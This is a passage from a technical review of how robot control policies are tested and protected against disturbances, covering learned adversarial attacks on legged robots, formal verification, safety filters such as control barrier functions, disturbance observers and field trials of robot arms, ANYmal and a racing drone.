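The attacks that need the least computation use the policy network's gradients. Schott and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each input affects the output and shifts the inputs in the most harmful direction. A rough calculation shows why this works better than noise. Suppose a torque depends equally strongly on each of the walker's 17 readings. Errors of equal size with random signs partly cancel, so together they change the torque by about √17, or 4.1, times as much as one error would. If the attacker chooses every sign, the effects add up to 17 times that of one error.

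Such a calculation covers only one moment, though, and a walking robot can usually recover from one bad step. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train adversaries that plan whole sequences of attacks on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

The first target was a basic policy that walks without seeing the terrain. In simulation, the attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues also ran four standard push tests with the same limit, including constant pushes, changing pushes and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

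These results are compatible. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a fall suggest that random pushes of this kind cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time. The attacker shows that some sequence of pushes within the same force limit reliably causes a fall.

People found such sequences hard to discover. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics a joystick and five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded. The fastest of the three took 4.0 seconds on average. A learned attacker with similar limits on what it could see and how fast it could react took 1.4 seconds.

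The second target was a much stronger policy from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. Here the attacker could change the walking commands by up to half a metre per second, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons of force. None of the three disturbances made the policy fail alone, but any two together did. Tests that vary one disturbance at a time would have missed all of these failures.

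Shi and colleagues then repeated an attack on the real robot, using only false orientations and commands because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces. The robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up when the limit was 2 degrees, both on hardware and in simulation. The match is encouraging, but they don't report how many hardware runs they did, and they tested the pushing attacks only in simulation.

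Controllers that don't use neural networks can have this weakness too. In simulation, a similar attack toppled a robot that used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a model of the robot's body.

Humanoids are still often tested with standard pushes. *HAFO* (2025) pushes a humanoid in eight fixed directions and raises the force until it loses stability, while *ADP* (2026) applies sudden changes of speed in four directions. Such tests are easy to repeat and give a clear threshold for each direction, but they don't search for harmful sequences of disturbances. Such sequences can matter a lot, as with the attacker that learned to wait for stairs before disturbing a humanoid.

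*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) extends the search to a humanoid robot's software. Attacking agents fake sensor and command messages, defending agents add checks, and each side adapts to the other. Without a defence, attacks stopped the mission in 30 of 40 episodes. In 30 further episodes, the robot ran a defence against attacks of the kind that had failed without one, and it missed its goal 16 times. Without an attack, the defence never stopped the mission, so some attacks seem to have worked by exploiting the defence.

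### When a search finds nothing

One reproducible fall proves that a policy can fail, at least in the simulator where it happened. A search that finds no fall proves much less, because the attacker may have been too weak to find one. The 3/n rule can't turn such a search into a bound on the failure rate in deployment, since an attacker's attempts aren't random samples of deployment conditions.

Shi and colleagues provide a good illustration. They trained attackers with different rewards and recorded whether each learned to make the robot fall:

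| Attacker's reward | Training rounds to settle | Robot fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | Yes |
| Exact opposite of the walking policy's reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for each step the robot stays up | 280 | No |
| No reward for tilting or shaking the body | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for overloading the motors | 720 | Yes |

The second row shows the type of attacker usually used in adversarial training. This one learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall, because walking badly reduced the robot's reward more than falling did. A researcher who had tried only this attacker might have concluded that the policy was safe.

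The same doubt applies to repaired policies. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the attacker present in 5% of cases. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the real robot withstood extra disturbances from the operator. These results are good evidence that the policy improved, but they don't prove that no attack can succeed. In another experiment, they repaired a policy that was weak against pushes to the left, and the next attacker toppled it with pushes to the right.

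When Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision, they left open whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker has already succeeded against a similar policy with a known weakness. Training several attackers with different rewards and random starts also helps, because each of Shi and colleagues' runs tended to settle on a single strategy. Neither step gives a numerical bound on the remaining risk.

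### Whether the worst cases could really happen

A fall in simulation matters less if the disturbance that caused it could never occur in reality, so Shi and colleagues tried to keep their attacks realistic. They measured the real robot's orientation errors on a flat indoor floor and found peaks of almost 3 degrees. They also limited how fast the attacks could change and penalised attackers that jumped between extremes, since real errors don't behave that way.

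These limits make each disturbance plausible, but not necessarily the sequence. Unlike a faulty sensor, the attacker watches the robot's state and times every error to do harm. Suppose a fall requires both the orientation error and the false command to have the right sign at five successive moments. If the signs were random and independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 attempts (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

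However, real disturbances are often not independent. A slippery slope makes the feet slide and worsens the orientation estimate at the same time. The true chance could therefore be much higher than such a calculation suggests. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible" but don't estimate it.

Adaptive stress testing handles plausibility more directly by scoring it, but the score is only as accurate as the probability model. Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures they found to be very rare in practice. In some, a pilot first flew opposite to the instruction. Others involved sudden manoeuvres that were even less likely than the model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful.

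Implausible timing is a weaker objection when someone might attack on purpose, as with the faked messages to the humanoid. Even without an attacker, it is useful to compare two policies by the smallest disturbance that makes each one fail, provided the search was equally thorough for both.

### What formal verification can add

Formal verification can prove that no failure exists within a stated set of conditions, which a search can't do. A common approach, reachability analysis, calculates all the states that a system could reach instead of simulating one run at a time.

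The one-variable system from the H-infinity example shows how. Its position follows x′ = x + u + w. Let the policy be u = −x/3, and let the push w be anything between −1 and 1. Then

x′ = (2/3)x + w

If x starts between −3 and 3, the next position is also between −3 and 3, because (2/3) × 3 + 1 = 3. The same holds at every later step. This calculation covers every starting point in that range and every possible sequence of pushes, including the worst one an attacker could choose.

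For a neural network, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so verification tools calculate a larger set that is sure to contain it. The extra states can make the proof fail. Suppose x lies between −3 and 3, u lies between −1 and 1, and a crude tool uses these ranges but ignores the fact that u always opposes x. It calculates that the next position could be anywhere from −5 to 5, then from about −7.7 to 7.7, and so on. Because the range keeps growing, the tool can't prove that the system is safe, even though it is. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for neural controllers often had large errors of this kind, and that later ones are more accurate and handle larger networks.

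Scale is still the main obstacle to formal verification. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), reachability analysis works for controllers with hundreds of neurons, but directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. Even the small network that only scores risk for He and colleagues' four-legged robot has 512 hidden neurons. A proof about a walking robot would also have to cover its body, its motors and every way its feet could meet the ground.

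Statistical versions scale better but give weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, uses recorded runs to compute a region that should contain a new run with a chosen probability. It assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and an unexpected disturbance breaks that assumption.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* avoids the size limit by leaving the large planner unverified. A small controller follows the planner's path, and the proof covers only how far the robot can stray from that path. As with the one-variable system, the designer has to state in advance how strong the disturbances can be.

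## Proofs and tests of controllers that correct a policy as it runs

Designers can also leave a trained policy unchanged and add a second controller that blocks dangerous actions or compensates for a disturbance. The second controller is usually much simpler than the policy, so engineers can sometimes prove that it works. The proof typically covers one limit, such as a minimum distance from a wall, whereas worst-case planning gives a guarantee about the policy's return.

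### Checking each action against a backup

Run-time assurance uses a monitor that can override the policy. The designer specifies a set of safe states and a backup controller, such as emergency braking. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe a common version called model predictive shielding, which repeats these steps at every update:

1. The monitor uses a model to predict where the policy's action would take the system by the next update.
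2. It simulates the backup controller from that point.
3. If the simulated system stays safe and reaches a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely, the policy's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The states from which the backup succeeds form the recoverable set. If the system starts in this set and the model is exact, the system stays safe, because the monitor allows only actions after which the backup would still succeed. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, which can be a neural network of any size.

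### A barrier for a braking cart

A control barrier function expresses the safety limit as a formula. Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. From speed v it needs v²/8 metres to stop, so at a distance d from the wall, the room left over after an emergency stop is

h = d − v²/8

The safe set contains the states where h is at least zero. At 6 metres per second, the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop. The function h is a control barrier function if some available action always satisfies

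rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it can't fall any further, so a cart that starts in the safe set stays there.

If u is the cart's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/4). With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 4(h/v − 1). At 6 metres per second, this gives the following limits:

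| Distance from wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 4.5 | 0 | −4 |

If the policy's action exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

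### What an unmodelled push does

Now suppose a wind missing from the model accelerates the cart towards the wall at 1 metre per second squared. At 4.5 metres the filter brakes fully, but the cart slows at only 3 metres per second squared. The condition requires h to stop falling, but h falls at 1.5 metres per second. The cart hits the wall at 3 metres per second.

The designer can prevent this by adding a margin. If the wind never exceeds 1, the cart can always slow at 3 or more, so the designer uses h = d − v²/6 and tightens the acceleration limit to match. At a speed of 6 metres per second, the filter now brakes fully 6 metres from the wall instead of 4.5. The margin works for any pattern of wind within the bound, but on a calm day the cart brakes 1.5 metres earlier than it needs to. A steady wind of 2 would still push the cart into the wall at about 3.5 metres per second.

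The margin shrinks the safe set to what *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls a robust invariant set. This set contains exactly the states from which some policy can stay safe against every disturbance within the bound. A cart 5 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second can stop in still air, but not if the wind may reach 1. For high-dimensional systems, the paper's method only approximates this set, using neural networks.

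Another approach is to accept a violation but limit its size. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops conditions under which small disturbances leave the system close to the safe set. An overrun may be acceptable if the cart's boundary is a painted line, but not if it is a wall. Without a margin, the cart would overrun the line by 1.5 metres in a wind of 1, and by 0.5 metres in a wind of 0.4.

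Controllers also need a safety margin for timing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that proofs in continuous time don't automatically apply to controllers that act at intervals or with a delay. If the cart's filter runs every 0.1 seconds, the cart can travel 0.6 metres between checks. Similarly, the theorem in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires the safety condition to hold at every moment of the predicted backup manoeuvre, but the paper's program checks only selected moments.

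### Blocking actions that would have been safe

A backup-based filter tests whether the backup would be safe, so it can override a policy that would also have been safe. Suppose a robot approaches a post at 6 metres per second and its policy is about to steer around it. The backup brakes in a straight line and needs 4.5 metres to stop. When the robot is 4.6 metres from the post, one more update at this speed would leave too little room to brake, so model predictive shielding stops the robot, even if the turn would have cleared the post.

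A method called gatekeeper also considers switching to the backup later, for example after the robot has passed the post. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes elsewhere. However, gatekeeper relies on a longer prediction, so an unmodelled push has more time to make it wrong.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the two sets of commands instead of switching between them. The backup's share is

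λ = e^(−βh)

so it rises smoothly to 1 as the safety margin h falls to zero. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup takes effect. They tested this on a modified F-16 whose human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in all the reported tests. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. The model also left out wind, so the proof doesn't cover gusts. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary and the aircraft bobbed up and down. These results show the method can work on a full-scale aircraft, but a person gave the commands, not a learned policy.

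### How often the override fires

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested run-time assurance with learned policies in simulation, under many disturbances. The policies choose each action and how long to hold it. Before each action, a monitor uses a linear model to predict the tilt at the end of the hold. If the predicted tilt exceeds a limit, the monitor substitutes a standard linear controller and the shortest hold.

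They ran 100 episodes per condition on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the policy:

| Condition | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mass, no disturbance | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 30% lighter | 30.5% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 30% heavier | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Weaker constant push | 26.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
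| Stronger constant push | 88.5% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Stronger periodic push | 77.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Stronger random impulses | 42.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The four rows with pushes probably describe different policies from the first three. Their undisturbed results match those of policies trained with masses randomized by up to 40%.

Every episode under these disturbances ended safely. But under the stronger constant push, a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, the backup chose nearly nine in ten actions. The safe outcome is therefore better evidence about the backup than about the policy. A success rate alone would not show this, and a stronger push could make the backup fail too.

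The quadrotor's low rates also offer limited reassurance, because the disturbances changed its thrust, which mainly affects height, while the monitor checks tilt. The tests don't show what would happen in a gust that tips the quadrotor over.

Training with randomized masses can reduce the need for overrides. The override rate fell from 30.5% to zero for the lighter pendulum and from 13.9% to 0.2% for the lighter cart-pole. It didn't fall for the heavier pendulum, where it was 5.0% without randomization and 6.4% with it.

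The proof covers much less than the tests. Haroon and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of how far the system is from balance. They prove that no backup action increases this measure if the linear model is exact, the motors stay below their limits and a numerical condition holds. The proof doesn't include outside disturbances. It also doesn't guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit, because one part of the state can grow while the overall measure falls.

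The numerical condition fails for a fourth system, a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. In the linear model, repeated backup actions would make some small errors grow by about 19% per update. The monitor never overrode the policy in the reported tests of this quadrotor, with masses 30% off or with changes in thrust, so the tests support the policy but can't show whether the backup would work if the policy failed.

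Faulty sensors are another weakness. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the policy if both use the same corrupted camera feed or map. The pendulum's monitor steps in only 1.9 degrees before the angle at which the backup would reach the motor's limit, so a tilt sensor that reads two degrees low could delay the monitor past that angle.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

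A run-time filter needs accurate readings and a model for as long as the robot operates. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead filters actions during training, so the policy learns to avoid danger and can later run without the filter.

Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle and α is 2 per second, so it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second towards the obstacle and 2 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. An unsafe action also reduces the policy's reward, and reduces it more if the filter has to change the action a lot. Without this penalty, training would discourage unsafe actions less, because the filter corrects them anyway.

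They trained four policies to move a point through a field of obstacles, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The first two policies are almost indistinguishable while the filter is on. When the filter is off, the policy trained with only the filter does worse than one trained with no protection. A filter can evidently hide a very weak policy, so designers should also test the policy alone in simulation.

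Most of the improvement without a filter seems to come from the penalty. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. It helped more when random noise disturbed the motion (91.7% against 87.6%). Removing the filter raises the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. The real robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have made it walk into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre-high steps, whereas with a policy trained without the safety additions it caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials or any tests with pushes, so the results show that the method can transfer to a real robot but not how reliable it is.

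The theorem shows that a filter designed for continuous time still nearly works in a simulator with short time steps. It covers only a point that moves at exactly the speed the controller commands, a much simpler system than a humanoid, and doesn't show that a humanoid will stay safe after the designer removes the filter.

### Estimating the push and cancelling it

A fixed margin always allows for the worst push, even in still air. A disturbance observer, like the one in the walking method *PACE*, estimates the current push instead. Suppose the cart's controller orders braking at 3 metres per second squared, but the cart slows at only 2. The observer estimates the push as the difference, 1, and the controller can cancel it by ordering braking at 4. Policies that adapt through memory can learn to do something similar, but an observer follows an explicit equation, so engineers can often prove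 a bound on its error.

The estimate can also make a safety filter less conservative. *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) adds both the estimate and its maximum error to the barrier condition. Suppose the wind can push the cart towards the wall at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second, the filter must reserve these stopping distances:

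| What the filter knows | Braking it can rely on (m/s²) | Distance to reserve (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Push is at most 2 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Push is 1, give or take 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Push is 0, give or take 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The shorter distances are safe only if the push stays within the estimated range for the roughly two seconds the cart takes to stop. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) therefore assumes that the disturbance changes slowly, no faster than a known rate. The estimate's error then settles within a fixed bound, but a sudden shove would violate the assumption.

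The error bounds can be too cautious. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) calculates its bound in advance from the largest possible disturbance and how sharply it can vary. It says the result "could be quite conservative in most cases" and suggests finding a tighter bound by simulating chosen disturbances. A tighter bound would make the filter less restrictive, but the guarantee would depend on whether those simulations included the worst case.

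An observer can estimate a disturbance without identifying its source. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines modelling errors and outside forces into one estimate, so an unexpectedly heavy cart and a headwind can lead to the same correction.

### Searching for a correction without a model

Extremum seeking needs no model of the disturbance. It makes small, rapid movements and uses a measured cost to find out which way to go. Saxena and colleagues used it for the robot arm that switches controllers when it touches a block. After contact, the action in each direction i is

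aᵢ = Δt √(αωᵢ) cos(ωᵢt + kJ)

where J is the cost, mainly the block's distance from the goal. Δt is the time step, α and k set the strength of the correction, and ωᵢ is a different frequency for each direction. When a movement reduces J, the kJ term slows the cycle, so that movement lasts longer. When a movement increases J, the cycle speeds up and the movement ends sooner. On average, the block drifts towards the goal at a speed of kα/2. The action also has a fixed maximum size, because a cosine never exceeds 1.

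Suppose friction can slow this drift by at most M and the goal moves at no more than v. Saxena and colleagues prove that the block comes as close to the goal as the designer chooses within

starting distance ÷ (kα/2 − M − v)

For example, if the block starts 0.3 metres away, kα/2 is 0.5 metres per second, M is 0.2 and v is 0.1, it arrives within 1.5 seconds. The proof requires kα/2 to exceed M + v and the oscillations to be fast enough. It also assumes that the block keeps responding to the arm, which is no longer true if the gripper loses contact.

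A separate proof covers the approach to the block, but it assumes the learned policy heads towards the block with bounded error. An unexpected disturbance could violate that assumption, so the proof doesn't show that the policy itself is robust.

The policy was trained in simulation on a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then tested on a table with patches of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The policy alone lost contact with the block on the roughest patch, while the combined controller pushed the block to the goal. The combined controller also followed a goal that moved in a circle on the same table and carried a block along a moving three-dimensional path, while the policy alone failed at both tasks. These results are example runs without success rates, so they don't show how often the combination works.

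Extremum seeking alone pushed the block off the table because it couldn't find a useful direction for the first push. The correction therefore depends on the learned policy to reach the block and start from a good position.

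## Physical machines: trials with disturbances and records of field use

A simulator contains only the disturbances that someone programmed into it, while a physical robot also encounters glare, loose gravel and worn parts. Researchers study how physical robots handle disturbances either by disturbing them on purpose and counting how often they recover, or by putting them to work and recording what goes wrong.

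### Interrupting robot arms

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms directly on hardware. A person watches each attempt and takes over when the arm goes wrong. These operators act consistently at easy moments, such as picking up a decorative knot, but much less so at delicate ones, such as hanging it on a small hook. The study's method, SiLRI, therefore varies how closely the policy copies them. In each state s, training minimises

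[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the policy's action, Q is its estimated return, and β(s) is the operators' typical action. The weight λ(s) grows where the policy strays too far from consistent operators, and shrinks towards zero where it stays within the allowed distance, which is wider where operators are inconsistent. At λ = 4, copying gets four-fifths of the weight. At λ = 0, only the estimated return counts.

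After training, Zhao and colleagues moved the objects while the arm was working, such as by shifting the knot just before the arm picked it up or turning a bin as the gripper approached its lid. They ran 15 trials of each method on each task. The table shows success without disturbance, then with it. HG-DAgger learns only by imitation, while the other three methods also use reinforcement learning.

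| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 47% | 100% → 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 47% → 27% | 67% → 47% |
| Hang a knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 60% | 87% → 80% |

The imitation policy closed the bin in 14 of 15 trials without disturbances, but only once with them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting to a limited set of states. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent such a drop, since HIL-SERL's successes on the bin also fell by more than half under disturbances.

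SiLRI's success rate on the knot fell by 47 percentage points, mainly because the arm reached the knot's new position but didn't close its gripper. This may be because SiLRI trained the gripper, unlike the rest of the arm, by plain imitation. But imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because picking up the spoon also requires a grasp, and SiLRI succeeded only one fewer time out of 15 when that task was disturbed. The arm approached the spoon again after someone moved it or it fell into the bowl.

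Fifteen trials give only a rough estimate. On three of the tasks, they were also less informative than 15 separate disturbances would be, because the team tested five new positions or directions three times each, and one difficult position could cause three failures. The totals under disturbance are more convincing, as SiLRI succeeded in 41 of 60 trials and the next best method in 20.

An overlapping team later trained the gripper by reinforcement learning too. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average recovery rate of 80.3%, but the disturbance tests were in simulation and used different tasks. It remains unclear whether better gripper training would have saved the knot.

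### Practising on the robot

In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on the real robot improves recovery. Two robot arms put a pair of earbuds into their charging case, a task with eight stages and millimetre tolerances. The policy first learned from human demonstrations. A second network, the critic, estimated the value of each action, and training shifted the policy's actions slightly towards those the critic rated higher. The resulting "offline" policy then learned from its own attempts on the robot.

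The team disturbed both versions of the policy, with 50 trials per disturbance:

| Disturbance | Recovery before practice | Recovery after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Put a grasped case or earbud back in the tray | 78% | 92% |
| Reopen a closed case, or close an open one | 82% | 94% |
| Dislodge an inserted earbud | 86% | 92% |
| Reshuffle the tray while the arm is reaching | 70% | 88% |

The offline policy coped fairly well when someone undid a step, because the scene then looked much like the start of that stage. It had more trouble when someone reshuffled the tray in mid-reach, since the demonstrations contained nothing like it, and practice helped most with this disturbance. Shi and colleagues suggest that the robot's own failures during practice left it in partly finished states, from which it learned to continue. This fits the maze experiments in which agents with more varied training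 data coped better with ice.

The difference between 78% and 92% is barely detectable with fifty trials, but total recoveries rose from 158 to 183 out of 200, which is unlikely to be luck. The gain could still come from having more data of any kind, because no comparison policy received an equal amount of extra demonstration data. Practice also slightly improved the robot's success rate on the undisturbed task, from 86% to 90%.

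Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, also began with demonstrations, but then froze the policy. Their method, ZPRL, compresses what the policy extracts from its observations into a short code z, usually of 8 to 32 numbers. Reinforcement learning adds a small correction to the code:

z̃ = z + λΔz

Here λ is a fixed scale, and the frozen policy turns the corrected code z̃ into movements. Practice can therefore improve when and how the robot uses movements it already knows, but it can't teach the robot entirely new ones.

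After 3.5 to 12.5 hours of practice per task, Yu and colleagues stopped the learning and ran ten trials of each test:

| Task | A person disturbs the object | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Place half an orange on a juicer | 70% | Plastic orange: 100% |
| Flip a model egg | 80% | New shape: 80%; new colour: 90%; real egg: 50% |
| Open a box with two latches | 60% | Shifted or rotated box: 70% |
| Put banknotes in a wallet | 50% | Extra objects in view: 40% |

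The average over all ten tests was 69%, but this includes tests with new objects and layouts. The four tests in which a person interfered averaged 65%. The real egg was hard to flip because it was softer than the model, and pushing the spatula in by a few centimetres was no longer enough.

Banknotes bend when someone disturbs them, and the demonstrations included few examples of recovering from this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ZPRL can't supply a missing skill such as flattening a bent note, which would require new demonstrations and an updated base policy. Practice had raised success on this task from 20% to 77.5% without disturbances, but the robot still recovered poorly when disturbed.

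These tests included only the final ZPRL policies, not the original policy, so they don't show how much practice improved robustness to these disturbances. The three studies also can't be used to rank the methods, because picking up an earbud again is a much smaller task than getting four disturbed banknotes into a wallet.

### Pushes, loads and slippery floors

Researchers can easily control the load on a walking robot or the surface under its feet, as Kumar and colleagues did with heavy loads and oily plastic.

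Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* describes a humanoid that, in 2026, walked well on surfaces it had not been trained on. Comparing it with other robots would require success rates on specified surfaces.

Pushes are harder to compare. Han and colleagues' 80-newton push was simulated, as were the pushes that toppled the four-legged ANYmal. On a real robot, nobody knows how hard a person shoved it unless someone measures the force. Even the force isn't enough, because the change in speed also depends on the push's duration and the robot's mass:

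change in speed = force × duration ÷ mass

A push of 80 newtons for 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 12-kilogram robot by about 1.3 metres per second, but that of a 50-kilogram robot by only about 0.3. A useful push test would report the force, the duration and the robot's mass, along with the direction of the push and the point in the stride when it arrived.

Researchers can also disturb a walking robot with obstacles that its sensors misread. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, did this with ANYmal, which uses depth cameras or a laser scanner to map the ground's height. They tested it on a foam block that looked solid but couldn't support a foot, and on a clear acrylic step that the sensors barely detected. In both cases, the policy relied on the map until a foot made contact, then corrected its estimate of the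 ground.

They also covered the sensors and sent the robot up and down two steps. It bumped into the first step, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. These demonstrations help show how the robot recovers, but they don't measure how often it does.

The tests on ordinary wooden steps included ten trials at each height. An earlier policy that walked without seeing the ground began to fail at 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. The earlier policy was already robust, so the aim was to use vision to walk faster without depending on it.

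### How ANYmal learned to distrust its map

Training had two stages, as in rapid motor adaptation. A "teacher" policy learned in simulation with perfect information about the terrain, friction and outside forces. A "student" policy then learned to imitate it from noisy height readings and the robot's sense of its own body. The student has a memory, and combines the two kinds of information as

b = g(b′) + α · l

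where l contains features of the height map, b′ is an estimate based on memory and current readings, g is a small network, and α is a set of weights between 0 and 1. When the weights are close to zero, the robot largely ignores the map and walks by feel.

The student learned to set these weights because its training included bad maps. The map had ordinary errors in 60% of episodes and was too noisy to use in 10%. In the other 30%, it had large offsets, like those that occur when snow gives way or the robot misjudges its position. Miki and colleagues also randomized the robot's mass, applied forces to its body and sometimes made the floor slippery.

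They also had to fix the simulator. Its first stairs had slightly sloping faces because a height map can't represent a vertical one. The policy learned to exploit these slopes and performed poorly on real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. This is a direct example of a policy exploiting an error in simulated physics, and it is better evidence for that mechanism than experiments with flawed rewards.

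### An alpine hike

Miki and colleagues then took ANYmal up Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The 2.2-kilometre route climbed 120 metres and included wet rock, tree roots and slopes of up to 38%. Overhanging plants sometimes appeared on the robot's map as solid obstacles. The robot finished in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people, and never fell.

People intervened only to swap batteries and reattach a shoe that had come off one of the robot's feet. A laboratory test of a policy would probably miss a problem like the lost shoe, and a robust policy can't fix it.

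The same controller ran on four ANYmals in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where they covered more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, caves and simulated urban spaces without falling. They encountered dust, fog, water and smoke, all of which degrade the map.

The hike and the competition together covered about 3.9 kilometres without a fall. If falls occur independently at a constant rate, a robot that falls once every 1.3 kilometres on average would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without falling. The team also reports no falls in its other outdoor deployments, which strengthens the evidence, but including them in a bound on the fall rate would require knowing their total length.

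A count of falls also leaves out other failures. In the step trials, the robot's most common failure on steps up to 30.5 centimetres was walking around the step. The review *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) also points out this behaviour. A detour may be sensible on a mountain, but it is a failure if the task requires climbing the step.

Miki and colleagues describe other situations that the robot might not handle. Near a narrow ledge, the sensors can't detect the ground beyond the edge, and the policy acts as if the surface continues, so the robot could step off. The robot also can't free a leg from a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, because these movements are too different from walking.

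The learned attackers described earlier are another reason for caution, because they caused falls under a policy from the team that won the underground competition. This is consistent with the hike, where the ground was difficult but the sensor errors were not timed to cause a fall.

In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) later trained separate skills for walking, jumping, climbing and crouching, and a higher-level policy to choose among them. This addresses the earlier robot's difficulty with high obstacles. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) applies terrain perception and parkour training to humanoids.

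### Twenty-five drone races

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races in which the drone Swift faced a different kind of disturbance, an opponent on the same course. Swift raced against three human champions, and each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time.

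Of Swift's ten losses, four followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. The policy received the drone's position, speed and orientation, the location of the next gate, and its own previous action. It had no information about the opponent, so it couldn't plan to avoid the other drone or slow down to protect a lead as human pilots sometimes did.

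Kaufmann and colleagues prepared Swift for the real course by using flight data to improve the simulator, rather than by randomizing the drone's dynamics. They trained a policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system measured the drone's exact position. They compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates and the simulator's predictions, and found two kinds of error. They added models of both to the simulator and continued training there.

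The position errors varied from flight to flight, so the model of these errors generated many plausible patterns of drift. The errors in predicted motion were more consistent, so a simpler model estimated them from the most similar moments in the recorded flights.

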